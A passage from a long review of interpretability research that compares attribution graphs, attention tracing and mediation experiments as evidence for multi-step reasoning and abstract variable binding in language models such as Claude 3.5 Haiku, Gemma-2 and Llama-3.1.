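None of the new answers appears in the Dallas prompt, and the Dallas features stayed active throughout. This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas features to find the capital.

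The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. When the experimenters replaced the Texas features, the shortcut couldn't keep "Austin" as the top prediction. But they pushed those features well below zero, so the experiments don't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes.

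### Is "Texas" a variable?

A programmer might write this question as `capital(state("Dallas"))`. The inner function returns a state, and the outer function can find the capital of any state it is given. The swaps suggest that the model is organised in a similar way, since the same later steps can produce Austin from Texas or Sacramento from California.

But the features in the middle represent Texas itself, a remembered fact about Dallas. An abstract variable would represent "the state in question" and be the same whether the city is Dallas or Oakland. The graph contains no such feature, and a pointer is unnecessary because the Texas features already contain the information the next step uses.

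The swaps also don't distinguish a general procedure for finding capitals from a collection of stored pairs. Activating the China features would produce "Beijing" even if the model had only learned that Texas goes with Austin and China goes with Beijing. A harder test would use an invented country whose capital the prompt supplies. The different activation strengths in the table are weak evidence against a fully general procedure. Features for places other than US states needed stronger activation, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those features fit less naturally into the rest of the circuit.

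The middle step looks like a single unit partly because the researchers grouped several features under one label in the diagram. The "Texas" group consists of features for different Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government. The researchers chose the groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to improve the results. Still, the features in a group aren't interchangeable in every prompt.

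### Sums and rhymes

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two kinds of calculation running in parallel. One works out the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The other estimates the size of the sum. The two combine late in the network to give 95.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The estimate of the size survived, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. (Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, though, and 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the neat explanation doesn't always work.)

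The model needs a middle step here because no feature that reads the two numbers directly can respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to no other pair. Such a feature's input is a term for the first number plus a term for the second, and the feature responds when this input is above a threshold. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature also responds to a pair that sums to 4 or 6.

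The feature for 6 and 9 is more general than a memorised answer to 36 + 59, because it works whatever the tens digits are, but less general than a variable, because it stores one fact about two particular digits. Ameisen and colleagues describe the whole process as a set of heuristics that build on one another rather than a coherent procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues found a middle step of another kind in rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers supplied the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving", the model completed it with "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised "habit" to 95%. When they supplied only "His hunger was", the same suppression changed the rest of the line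 from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The features for the planned word therefore influence the words leading up to it, but they are the ordinary features for that word. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The Dallas case therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a middle step, but not how often it does.

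Some failures come from error terms, which are nodes with no inputs, so a path traced back from the answer stops there. In one prompt, a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

Features can also be too specific, a problem that got worse with larger transcoders. The researchers took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A search for an abstract variable could fail in the same way if a transcoder divides one general representation among many narrow features.

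The graph may also describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of disabling the first feature in the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed activations in both the original and the altered model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so the graph is less reliable for long chains than for single links.

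For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, a version of the method that uses a separate transcoder for each layer finds a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduces them to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other from layer to layer in the original model, and the simpler graph can't show this.

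### Open tools

Other researchers can now build attribution graphs without access to Anthropic's models. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses graphs from Neuronpedia, a public platform for examining features, and repeats the change from Dallas to Oakland. It also covers prompts about a basketball player, the opposite of "small" and a muscle. When the experimenters changed the place or other entity in the prompt, 64% of early-layer features (layer 6.3 on average) still applied. Features that promote a particular answer came later, in layer 16.4 on average, and were more specific to one prompt.

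This fits the Dallas graph, which has general features for the question and specific ones for the answer. However, the Dallas and Oakland prompts differ by only one word, so we would expect them to share many early features even if the model had memorised both answers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to a numerical task that researchers had already partly explained in GPT-2.

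### Why attention heads look where they do

Because the attention patterns are frozen, attribution graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes their graphs essentially useless for some prompts. The ABA task would presumably be one of them, because explaining it requires showing why the model selects "ks" over "ixe".

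Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head's queries and keys are linear transformations of the residual stream. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the comparison of a query with a key becomes a sum over pairs of features:

q · k = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + remainder

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activity and direction of a feature at the position the head attends from, and bⱼ and vⱼ are the activity and direction of a feature at a position it might attend to. The matrix W combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder covers biases and anything the features don't capture. A large term means that a particular pair of features increases the head's attention to the second position.

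The researchers also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each attention head. Distant layers are connected by too many possible chains of heads for this calculation, so the researchers use features of the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoder features. Each edge then crosses only one layer of attention, but effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, an early group of heads adds the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally". Later heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of these later heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. So in a large model, even a simple case of induction can depend on a category as well as on matching tokens. The category is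 the same whatever the particular name, so it has some of the invariance of a role, but it still depends on the meaning of "Aunt".

The clearest example of something like a pointer comes from a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. A feature for "correct answer" is active around 1945, and certain attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to that feature and copy the letter "B". Suppressing the feature at B and activating it at A or C changed the model's answer.

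This mechanism has two properties of a symbol. "Correct answer" is a role that any option can fill, and the heads use it to find content stored at another position. The experiment resembles patching a role in the ABA task. But the first part of the computation, recognising that 1945 is correct, relies on a remembered fact, and the researchers could not trace it fully because of error terms.

The same method can also show that a plausible middle step is missing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads responds if the stated colour and the fruit match, and another responds if they don't. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help the model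 check that 18 + 5 = 23, apparently also without first computing the sum. So a question that seems to require two steps may need only a direct comparison.

### Logic with true and false

Logic problems are closer to the ABA task than questions about Texas, because the prompt supplies the facts. For example:

```
A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". C is true because B is false, and changing B to true would make C false. The model cannot get the answer from anything it learned about the letters A and B.

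*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied such problems with 11 kinds of logical rule. Some problems have an extra middle step, where the model must derive the value of a new letter before it can answer. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and analysed only pairs in which the model answered both problems correctly.

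They first replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the logical expression in middle layers, and removing the final question in late layers. This order held in all four models, even when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't just follow the order of the text. The late effect of the question is less informative, because any model has to have its answer ready at the end of the prompt.

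Next, Chen and colleagues used activation patching to restore B's original value in a prompt where they had changed it. In early layers, the patch worked at the word "True" or "False" that gives B's value. In middle layers, it worked at the last token of the expression, and in late layers at the end of the question. To see how the value reaches the expression, they looked at prompts in which the facts came last. In these prompts, the effect of patching at the truth value fell in middle layers, while the effect of patching at a mention of the letter rose. They interpret this as the model looking up the letter's value, much as binding IDs link a name to an attribute. They call this universal across their models, but report that it was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

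The model sometimes keeps using the facts after that point. Patching the truth values in late layers still had some effect, especially in two-step problems. Across groups of problems, this effect tended to increase with difficulty (the average correlation was 0.45). A model that had already reduced the facts to a single result would not need to use them again, so the stages overlap at least on hard problems.

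Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of head from their attention patterns. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, transmission heads gather information at the end of each part, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the words "True" and "False". The researchers disabled the leading heads of each kind and measured the change in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3-14B with the facts first:

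| Heads disabled | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Other heads, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

Disabling the identified heads hurts this model much more than disabling random ones, so the model clearly relies on them. In this model, fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads only when the researchers disable 32 or more heads, although the paper says this holds for any number. The ablations test whether the model needs these heads, not how much of its performance the heads could restore on their own.

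The results for the other families are much weaker. Llama answered only 60.2% of these problems correctly before the ablation, and guessing would give about 50%. Disabling eight heads of any of the three kinds reduced this to 55.2%, and disabling more made almost no difference. The score probably stays at that level because the model gives the same answer every time. Mistral started at 99.4%, but disabling random heads also made it do badly. The selection of problems is also less reliable for these two models. They answered both versions correctly in only 35 to 40% of pairs, and random guessing would achieve 25%, so some of the analysed answers may have been lucky guesses.

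Chen and colleagues found only one earlier study of how language models do propositional logic, *A Implies B* by Hong and colleagues (2024). They describe it as a study of simpler problems built on implication, in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Hong and colleagues searched for a circuit of individual heads and sorted the heads into four types. Locating heads find the relevant rule, mover heads carry information to where the model uses it, and processing and decision heads turn it into an answer. Similar circuits appeared in all three models.

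In both studies, the model can't have memorized the letters' values, because the same letter is true in one prompt and false in another. The model has to link each letter to its value when it reads the prompt, which is variable binding. The evidence for an abstract variable is weaker. Each letter can take only two values, so these problems can't show whether the same mechanism would carry an arbitrary token, as the ABA mechanism does. A patch that restores B also restores everything that follows from B, so to show that the model computes a new letter's value as a separate step, an experimenter would have to replace that value alone, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas.

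## Do mediation and attribution graphs support each other?

Mediation experiments and attribution graphs both describe models that work in stages. Yang and colleagues found that models use early, middle and late attention heads to complete ABA prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by representing Texas before it answers Austin. But the two methods answer different questions, so stages found with one are not necessarily evidence for stages found with the other.

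| | Mediation | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this part of the model carry the difference between two prompts? | Which features led to this answer? |
| Units | Attention heads or whole layers | Features |
| Prompts | An average over many pairs | One |
| Hypothesis | Predicts a particular answer in advance | Comes from reading the finished graph |
| Network | The original model | A substitute for its MLPs, with checks in the original |
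| Usual controls | Shuffled scores, random heads, ablation | Suppressing or swapping features |

An attention head is a fixed part of the model, so two researchers can check whether they are studying the same one. But a head can have several functions. Kamath and colleagues label each head by what it does on a given prompt, and they expect that it may do other things on other prompts. A feature comes closer to having one meaning, but it depends on the transcoder, and a larger transcoder may split it into several features.

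Averaging mediation effects over 200 prompt pairs can hide that a head accounts for the whole effect on half of them and none of it on the rest. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it covers a single prompt, but it can't show whether that prompt is typical.

Mediation also finds only what its prompts can reveal. A head that pushed the model towards some third token would get a low score, however important it was. An attribution graph can contain steps nobody predicted, such as the direct path from Dallas to Austin. But graphs leave more room for interpretation. Even after pruning, according to Ameisen and colleagues, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a person has to decide which of them belong together.

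The two methods are less independent than they appear in the table. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features, they set one part of the original model to a value from another prompt, which is close to activation patching. They got their hypothesis from the attribution graph, but the best evidence for it came from this intervention, which resembles a mediation experiment.

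### What frozen attention hides

The most serious mismatch concerns attention. Standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what a head carried from one position to another but not why it attended where it did. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the same criticism of several earlier methods that build circuits from features. Open tools still freeze attention. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a library for training transcoders and drawing graphs, lists this first among its limitations.

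Suppose a retrieval head at the end of an ABA prompt gives "ks" an attention weight of 0.8 and "ixe" a weight of 0.1. Its output is mostly the value at "ks", and the graph has a strong edge from "ks" to the answer. If the model represents the role "first item" at the final "^", that representation affects the answer by making the first weight large and the second small. The graph treats both weights as constants, so this effect contributes nothing to any edge. If the role has no other effect on the answer, pruning removes it. A variable could therefore determine the answer and still be missing from the graph.

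Ameisen and colleagues seem to have encountered a mild case of this. Their model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". They suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to.

Freezing does not affect Yang and colleagues' three types of head equally:

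| Head type | Where it looks under ABA and ABB | What a graph with frozen attention could show |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | First item or second item of a solved example | Position information arriving, but not the match that selected it |
| Symbolic induction | Third item of each solved example, under both rules | Role information moving to the end of the prompt |
| Retrieval | First item or second item of the last line | The token moving to the end, but not the role that selected it |

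Symbolic induction heads attend to roughly the same positions under both rules, but what they copy differs. An ordinary attribution graph could therefore provide useful evidence about them, but much less about the other two types. This is unfortunate because the retrieval heads supply Yang and colleagues' best evidence for indirection, which is that a role determines where these heads attend.

### How far attention tracing closes the gap

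Kamath and colleagues' extension splits the comparison between a query and a key into contributions from pairs of features. For the ABA task, what matters is how much better "ks" matches the query than "ixe" does. Under the usual formula for attention, the ratio of the two weights is

a(ks) / a(ixe) = exp[ q · (k(ks) − k(ixe)) / √d ]

Anything the two keys have in common cancels out. Suppose the exponent is 2, with 1.7 coming from features for roles and 0.3 from features for particular tokens. The head then gives "ks" about 7.4 times as much weight as "ixe". Without the role features, it would give "ks" only about 1.3 times as much. A measurement like this would test the claim about retrieval heads more directly than a correlation between queries and roles.

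An example from Kamath and colleagues suggests that attention heads could use a mixture of token-specific and abstract information. The prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue", and Claude 3.5 Haiku later has to continue "Aunt Mary". The heads that lead it to "Sue" respond to a token match, between a feature for "Mary" in the query and a feature for "the token after Mary" in the key, and to a category match, between features for names of aunts and uncles in both. A retrieval head might likewise combine a role with traces of the token, so it would be useful to measure how large each part is.

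Kamath and colleagues left positional effects for later work, which limits what their method can show about identity rules. In many models, including the Llama family, the network rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. A preference for tokens at a certain distance can therefore affect attention without appearing as a feature in the residual stream. This matters because copying by distance is one of the main alternative explanations to the use of variables.

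Their method also explains a position's attention score, but its attention weight depends on the scores of all positions. This is less of a problem when only two candidate positions matter, as in the last line of an ABA prompt.

The third limit is that many heads can contribute to the same behavior. To stop the model copying "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to change the input to 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads had taken over when earlier ones stopped attending. In Llama-3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found at most about 35 significant heads of each type, or 0.7% of the total. The models, tasks and criteria differ, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that the significant heads make up the whole mechanism.

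Two recent papers offer other ways to study attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. In language models, they found parts for categories of meaning and for binding, the link between items that belong together. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining what an attention head does across ordinary text. This should help to show whether a label based on one task describes what the head does in general.

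So far, the attribution graphs don't cover tasks that closely match Yang and colleagues'. Kamath and colleagues list learning from examples and binding as applications they still want to explore. The closest tasks in their work, and in the work of Ameisen, Draye and their colleagues, involve sentences about opposites and an analogy between capital cities. None of these requires the model to infer an arbitrary rule from examples made of arbitrary tokens.

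Mediation and attribution graphs match best on a French sentence, *Le contraire de "petit" est*, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand". An earlier graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large" but didn't show how the change happened. Kamath and colleagues used attention tracing to find that a limited set of attention heads produces the change, and that a feature for "opposite" in the query helps to direct those heads. When they suppressed this feature, the model predicted words like "peu" and "faible", near-synonyms of "petit".

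Yang and colleagues tried to produce a similar switch between antonyms and synonyms by patching heads. Both experiments suggest that a model represents a relation separately from the word it applies to. However, the French sentence names the relation, while the model in Yang and colleagues' task has to infer it from solved pairs, so the graph provides no evidence about the abstraction stage.

### Two steps inferred from examples

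*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* comes closer to joining the two lines of research, because it uses mediation to look for a middle step like Texas. Each prompt gives pairs without explaining how they are related:

```
normal prompt              alternative prompt
Shanghai, Beijing.         Nagoya University, 81.
...                        ...
Birmingham,                EPFL,

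answer: London             answer: 41
```

To complete the normal prompt, the model must name the capital of the country a city is in. To complete the alternative prompt, it must give the telephone code of the country where a university is located. The university is EPFL, which is in Switzerland. The experimenters copied activations at the last token from the alternative prompt into the normal one. If the activations represent Switzerland, the model should now answer "Bern". Like "ixe" in Yang and colleagues' abstract pair, "Bern" is not the right answer to either prompt.

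The paper measures the effect as a share of the original lead:

effect = (lead before − lead after) / lead before

Here the lead is the logit of "London" minus the logit of "Bern". An effect of 1 means that the lead has fallen to zero. Because the effect could rise just because the logit of "London" fell, the experimenters also recorded where "Bern" ranked among all possible tokens.

In Gemma-2-27B, with 20 examples per prompt, two neighbouring heads in layer 24 had by far the strongest effect. Before the patch, the predicted capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Patching only these heads moved it into the top ten at least 73% of the time and into first place more than 40% of the time. In two other experiments, with landmarks instead of cities in the normal prompt, patching the same heads moved it into the top ten 66% and 69% of the time.

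The heads could have carried "Bern" itself instead of Switzerland. The experimenters checked the model's ordinary predictions when the prompt asked for a telephone code, and the capital had almost no probability. This makes it unlikely that the heads transferred the capital directly, though a head can hold information that never appears in the final probabilities.

Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, tracked whether the answer should be a capital or a telephone code. They produced similar outputs even when the experimenters shuffled the answers, so the examples revealed the type of answer but not the connection. This arrangement resembles the Dallas graph, in which one set of features represents the place and another promotes a capital.

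The methods complement each other here. The mediation results cover many entities and several kinds of question, so they are better evidence that the model reuses its middle step than a single graph is. But the experimenters patched only the last token. Earlier layers may have already worked out at "EPFL" that the university is Swiss, with the heads in layer 24 just carrying the result. The paper calls these heads "bridge-resolving", but the experiment supports the weaker claim that they move the country to where the model uses it. A graph can trace the path further back, as one did from Texas to Dallas.

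Some of the same heads can also carry middle steps other than countries. In a second set of puzzles, the middle step was one of 36 companies, for instance between a product and the city where its maker is headquartered. The experimenters found six influential pairs of heads, including the pair in layer 24 and another pair that had carried countries. However, each pair separated companies less clearly than it separated countries.

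Gemma-2-2B gave weaker results. Its accuracy ranged from 23% (linking landmarks to telephone codes) to 72% (linking cities to capitals). Patching again pointed to a small number of heads, but their effects were much weaker and their outputs distinguished the countries less clearly. The paper suggests that larger models have more specialised components. But with only two model sizes, and the smaller model failing so often, it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of failing at the task.

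In both models, the intermediate step is a recalled fact. The agreement between this experiment and the Dallas graph strengthens the case that language models compute intermediate results they don't state. It adds little to the case that they use abstract variables, because Switzerland and Texas are specific content rather than roles that different content could fill.

### Information pooled from several examples

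In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how information from separate examples reaches the end of a prompt. They tested Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, such as putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital.

Their units are links between positions. To cut the link from position A to position B, they ran the model on a prompt with random words in place of the examples, then gave B the keys and values that A had in that run, in every layer and head at once. All other positions still received A's normal keys and values.

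They first kept only the links that a simple account requires. Each example's input can affect its own output, each output can affect the final separator, and so can the new input. Every example thus contributes separately. They then restored links between examples and chose the smallest set that worked well. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

| Task | Full model | Examples separate | Chosen links |
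|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |

For copying, the chosen links are the same as in the simple account. Each task had only 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the drops for capitals and capitalisation are far too large for that. Examples in those two tasks depend on information from earlier examples. In Gemma-2 27B, the gap for capitals was much smaller (80% with separate examples and 89% for the full model), but the gap for capitalisation was even larger (34% and 100%).

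Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the links carry. Replacing the information from the examples with information from other valid examples of the same task did not hurt performance, so the final separator receives information about the task, not the particular words. Mismatched pairs such as "France" and "London" ruined performance in four tasks, but not in naming an athlete's sport, where the model needed only the information that the prompt paired people with sports.

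Much of this fits the account of abstraction and symbolic induction. The model builds a representation at the end of each example in lower layers, and heads in middle and upper layers combine these representations. The heads that produce function vectors belong mostly to this later group. Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads in Llama-3.1 70B appear to belong mostly to it too, since they correlate highly with function-vector heads.

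The result on attention is also consistent with the mediation evidence. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or the queries in the pooling step with ones from other valid prompts, and no accuracy changed by more than four percentage points. Where the final separator attends therefore seems to depend on the prompt's layout rather than on particular words. The same is broadly true of symbolic induction heads, which attend to the third item of each example. Freezing attention would therefore hide relatively little at this stage.

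The links between examples are harder to fit into the three stages. Yang and colleagues describe an abstraction head as comparing tokens within one example. But their abstract prompt pair changes the rule in every solved example at once, and they patched the third items together, so the experiment can't show whether the second example's representation of the role came from that example alone. The attention patterns were sharper in the second example than in the first. Earlier examples may have helped, but other explanations are possible.

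Another experiment shows why such help might matter. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and past, so they fit both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but the version with separate examples fell to 56%. A larger set of links between positions raised this to 90%.

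Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the information that the three clear examples sent to the end of the prompt. Accuracy fell to 2% when the replacement came from a prompt with only ambiguous verbs, as expected, but it still fell to 46% when the replacement came from a prompt with only clear verbs. The clear examples had apparently become more influential because the other examples in their prompt were ambiguous. Replacing the information from the ambiguous examples made no significant difference.

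A single ABA example is enough to distinguish ABA from ABB, so the model may have little need for this step on Yang and colleagues' prompts. If so, a method that starts by hypothesizing three types of attention head could miss a process that matters when examples are less clear.

### Tracing a mechanism that researchers already knew

Researchers can test a method by applying it to a model whose workings they partly understand. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. They found MLP neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt.

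In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and drew an attribution graph for the sentence about 1711. The transcoder's predictions matched the model's 59% of the time. The researchers picked the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, then calculated which years each feature promoted when the year in the prompt changed.

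The features were relevant, and many favoured larger numbers, but they didn't neatly reproduce the neurons' behaviour. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

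Other features tracked patterns that the earlier study had not described. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of contrasts like "pros and cons". Finding it shows the value of not fixing a hypothesis in advance. It is less clear whether the feature helps with this task, because the analysis looked at each feature's output in isolation.

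Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have brought in distractions, and that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. This matters for identity rules because a graph for one ABA prompt might contain features that apply only to certain kinds of token, and so look like a list of special cases. A set of narrow features can still cover a general rule together, but one graph can't show the full range of tokens the set covers.

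*Latent Concept Disentanglement* trained a small transformer to infer from examples how much to add to a number. The model's average internal vectors for each amount lay almost exactly on a straight line, in order of size. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest amounts made the model add an amount in between. The model thus represents each rule as a point on a scale. A method that looks for sparse features could divide this scale into separate pieces, and a reader might then mistake one general representation for many specialized ones.

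Goodfire's test also favoured transcoders, because the known mechanism relies heavily on MLPs, which transcoders replace. Success on it would be little evidence of whether graphs can recover a mechanism that depends on which positions attention heads attend to.

### Benchmarks and rival circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a wider benchmark that tests interpretability methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the components and connections that a task needs. The best methods on this part estimated the effect of each patch from gradients or learned which parts of the model to keep. The other part tests how well a method finds a variable inside an activation. Distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the variable to learn where the activation encodes it, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are closely related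 to transcoders, did no better than the model's raw neurons.

This supports some caution about inferring variables from features. It doesn't settle how good attribution graphs are, because a graph connects many features and researchers test the result with interventions. It also doesn't validate every mediation study, because a method can find a variable efficiently only after someone has proposed the right one.

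A method can also pass every test and still leave several explanations possible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When the search started from algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms could match one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

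In the ABA task, for example, a model could have two early heads, one that detects when the third item matches the first and another that detects when it matches the second. Exactly one of these matches occurs in every prompt, so either head alone is enough to identify the rule. One researcher might publish a circuit containing the first head and another a circuit containing the second, and both circuits would solve every prompt.

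Even if mediation and attribution graphs both identify the first head, we still wouldn't know whether it represents a role or a label for the rule, because ABA and ABB prompts don't separate the two. New prompts could help us tell which it represents.

Large language models may be more constrained than Méloux and colleagues' small networks, because each component has to serve many tasks. But they also have far more components that can perform the same function, so there is no reason to assume the problem disappears with size.

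### What agreement would add

Agreement between two methods is the strongest evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons. A mediation score can mislead if the two prompts differ in a way the experimenter overlooked, while an attribution graph can mislead if the transcoder computes the same output differently from the model. If both methods found the same role in the same heads of one model, on the same ABA prompts, neither mistake would easily explain the result.

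Each method would also provide evidence that the other lacks. The graph could describe what the heads read and write, using features that nobody chose with ABA in mind. Mediation could show that the same heads matter for hundreds of other token combinations. To connect these findings, attention tracing would have to show that features for roles make the retrieval heads attend to "ks".

The existing results don't agree in this sense. They come from different models and tasks, and they mostly share only the order of their steps. That order is weak evidence of agreement, because influence in an attribution graph can only run from earlier layers to later ones, and almost any task learned from examples would produce early, middle and late steps in a mediation experiment.

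Even the number of steps in an attribution graph depends partly on the method. The penalty on active features favors transcoders that replace a long chain of steps with a few direct effects, as happened in Ameisen and colleagues' Copenhagen analogy. The count may therefore reflect the transcoder rather than the original model.

The middle stage also holds different contents: a role for ABA prompts, Texas for Dallas, Switzerland for EPFL, and a task pooled from several examples for the past tense. A model might use one general system to pass along all of these intermediate results, and the heads in Gemma-2-27B that carry both countries and companies are weak evidence that it does. But in Llama-3.1 70B, the heads that matter most for abstraction in identity rules hardly overlap with those for word pairs. If the early stages of two tasks can differ that much within one model and under one method,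 a similar position in the network is a poor reason to treat stages from different studies as the same.

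## Are these mechanisms symbolic, or do they only approximate symbols?

Even if a language model completes ABA lines in the three stages that Yang and colleagues describe, people could still disagree about whether it processes symbols. It might have learned a symbol system like the ones in computer programs, with vectors in place of memory cells, or something that behaves like one only on short, tidy prompts. A program that looks up a variable works equally well whatever the variable contains and however many other variables there are, until it runs out of memory. An approximation should get gradually worse, in ways that depend on the content or the number of items.

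### Two papers with an author in common

Yang and colleagues lean towards calling the mechanisms symbolic. They write that their results conflict with descriptions of language models as "stochastic parrots", and also with the claim, made by Marcus and others, that a network needs innate machinery for symbols. They think Fodor and Pylyshyn were right in one respect, because networks seem to acquire abstract reasoning "only by developing their own form of symbol processing".

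Two results from Yang and colleagues are hard to explain with associations between particular tokens. Patching a role pushes the model towards a token that is not the right answer to either prompt, and a decoder trained on some tokens can read the role from entirely different ones. But the researchers leave open whether models implement symbolic processes precisely or only approximate them. They add that the same question applies to people, whose reasoning also depends on content.

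Griffiths and colleagues (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026) approach the question from psychology. One of them, Taylor Webb, also worked on the study of ABA and ABB. They start from the traditional evidence that human minds use symbols: people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has produced before, and learn from a few examples. Neural networks now do all of this too, so these abilities are no longer evidence that a mind works with symbols. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 writes have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares.

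Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols, based on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses. "Repeat the first item" correctly describes the ABA task at the computational level, whatever happens inside the model. At the algorithmic level, Griffiths and colleagues think both networks and people approximate symbolic systems. For example, people learning artificial rules use shortcuts that depart from the symbolic ideal. Neural networks trained on many small learning problems predict the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

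They acknowledge a weakness in this case, which is that it compares people with models that learned in a very different way. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on a human amount of text are much less impressive.

The two papers are mostly compatible. Griffiths and colleagues say that defending symbols at the algorithmic level now requires new evidence, such as a demonstration that networks succeed by implementing a symbolic system. Yang and colleagues offer evidence of that kind for a few simple tasks. Both could be right if networks contain some symbolic mechanisms and use them imperfectly.

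If networks can reason abstractly only by building symbols, their success suggests that anything with these abilities, including a person, probably has symbols inside. But finding a mechanism in successful models doesn't show that no other mechanism could succeed. Li and Webb trained networks that answered ordinary ABA and ABB prompts almost perfectly without the role vector, though the ones with small vocabularies failed once the tokens changed roles. A weaker claim, that success on unfamiliar material requires something like a variable, is more plausible and allows for mechanisms that only approximate symbols.

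### A transformer built to run symbolic rules

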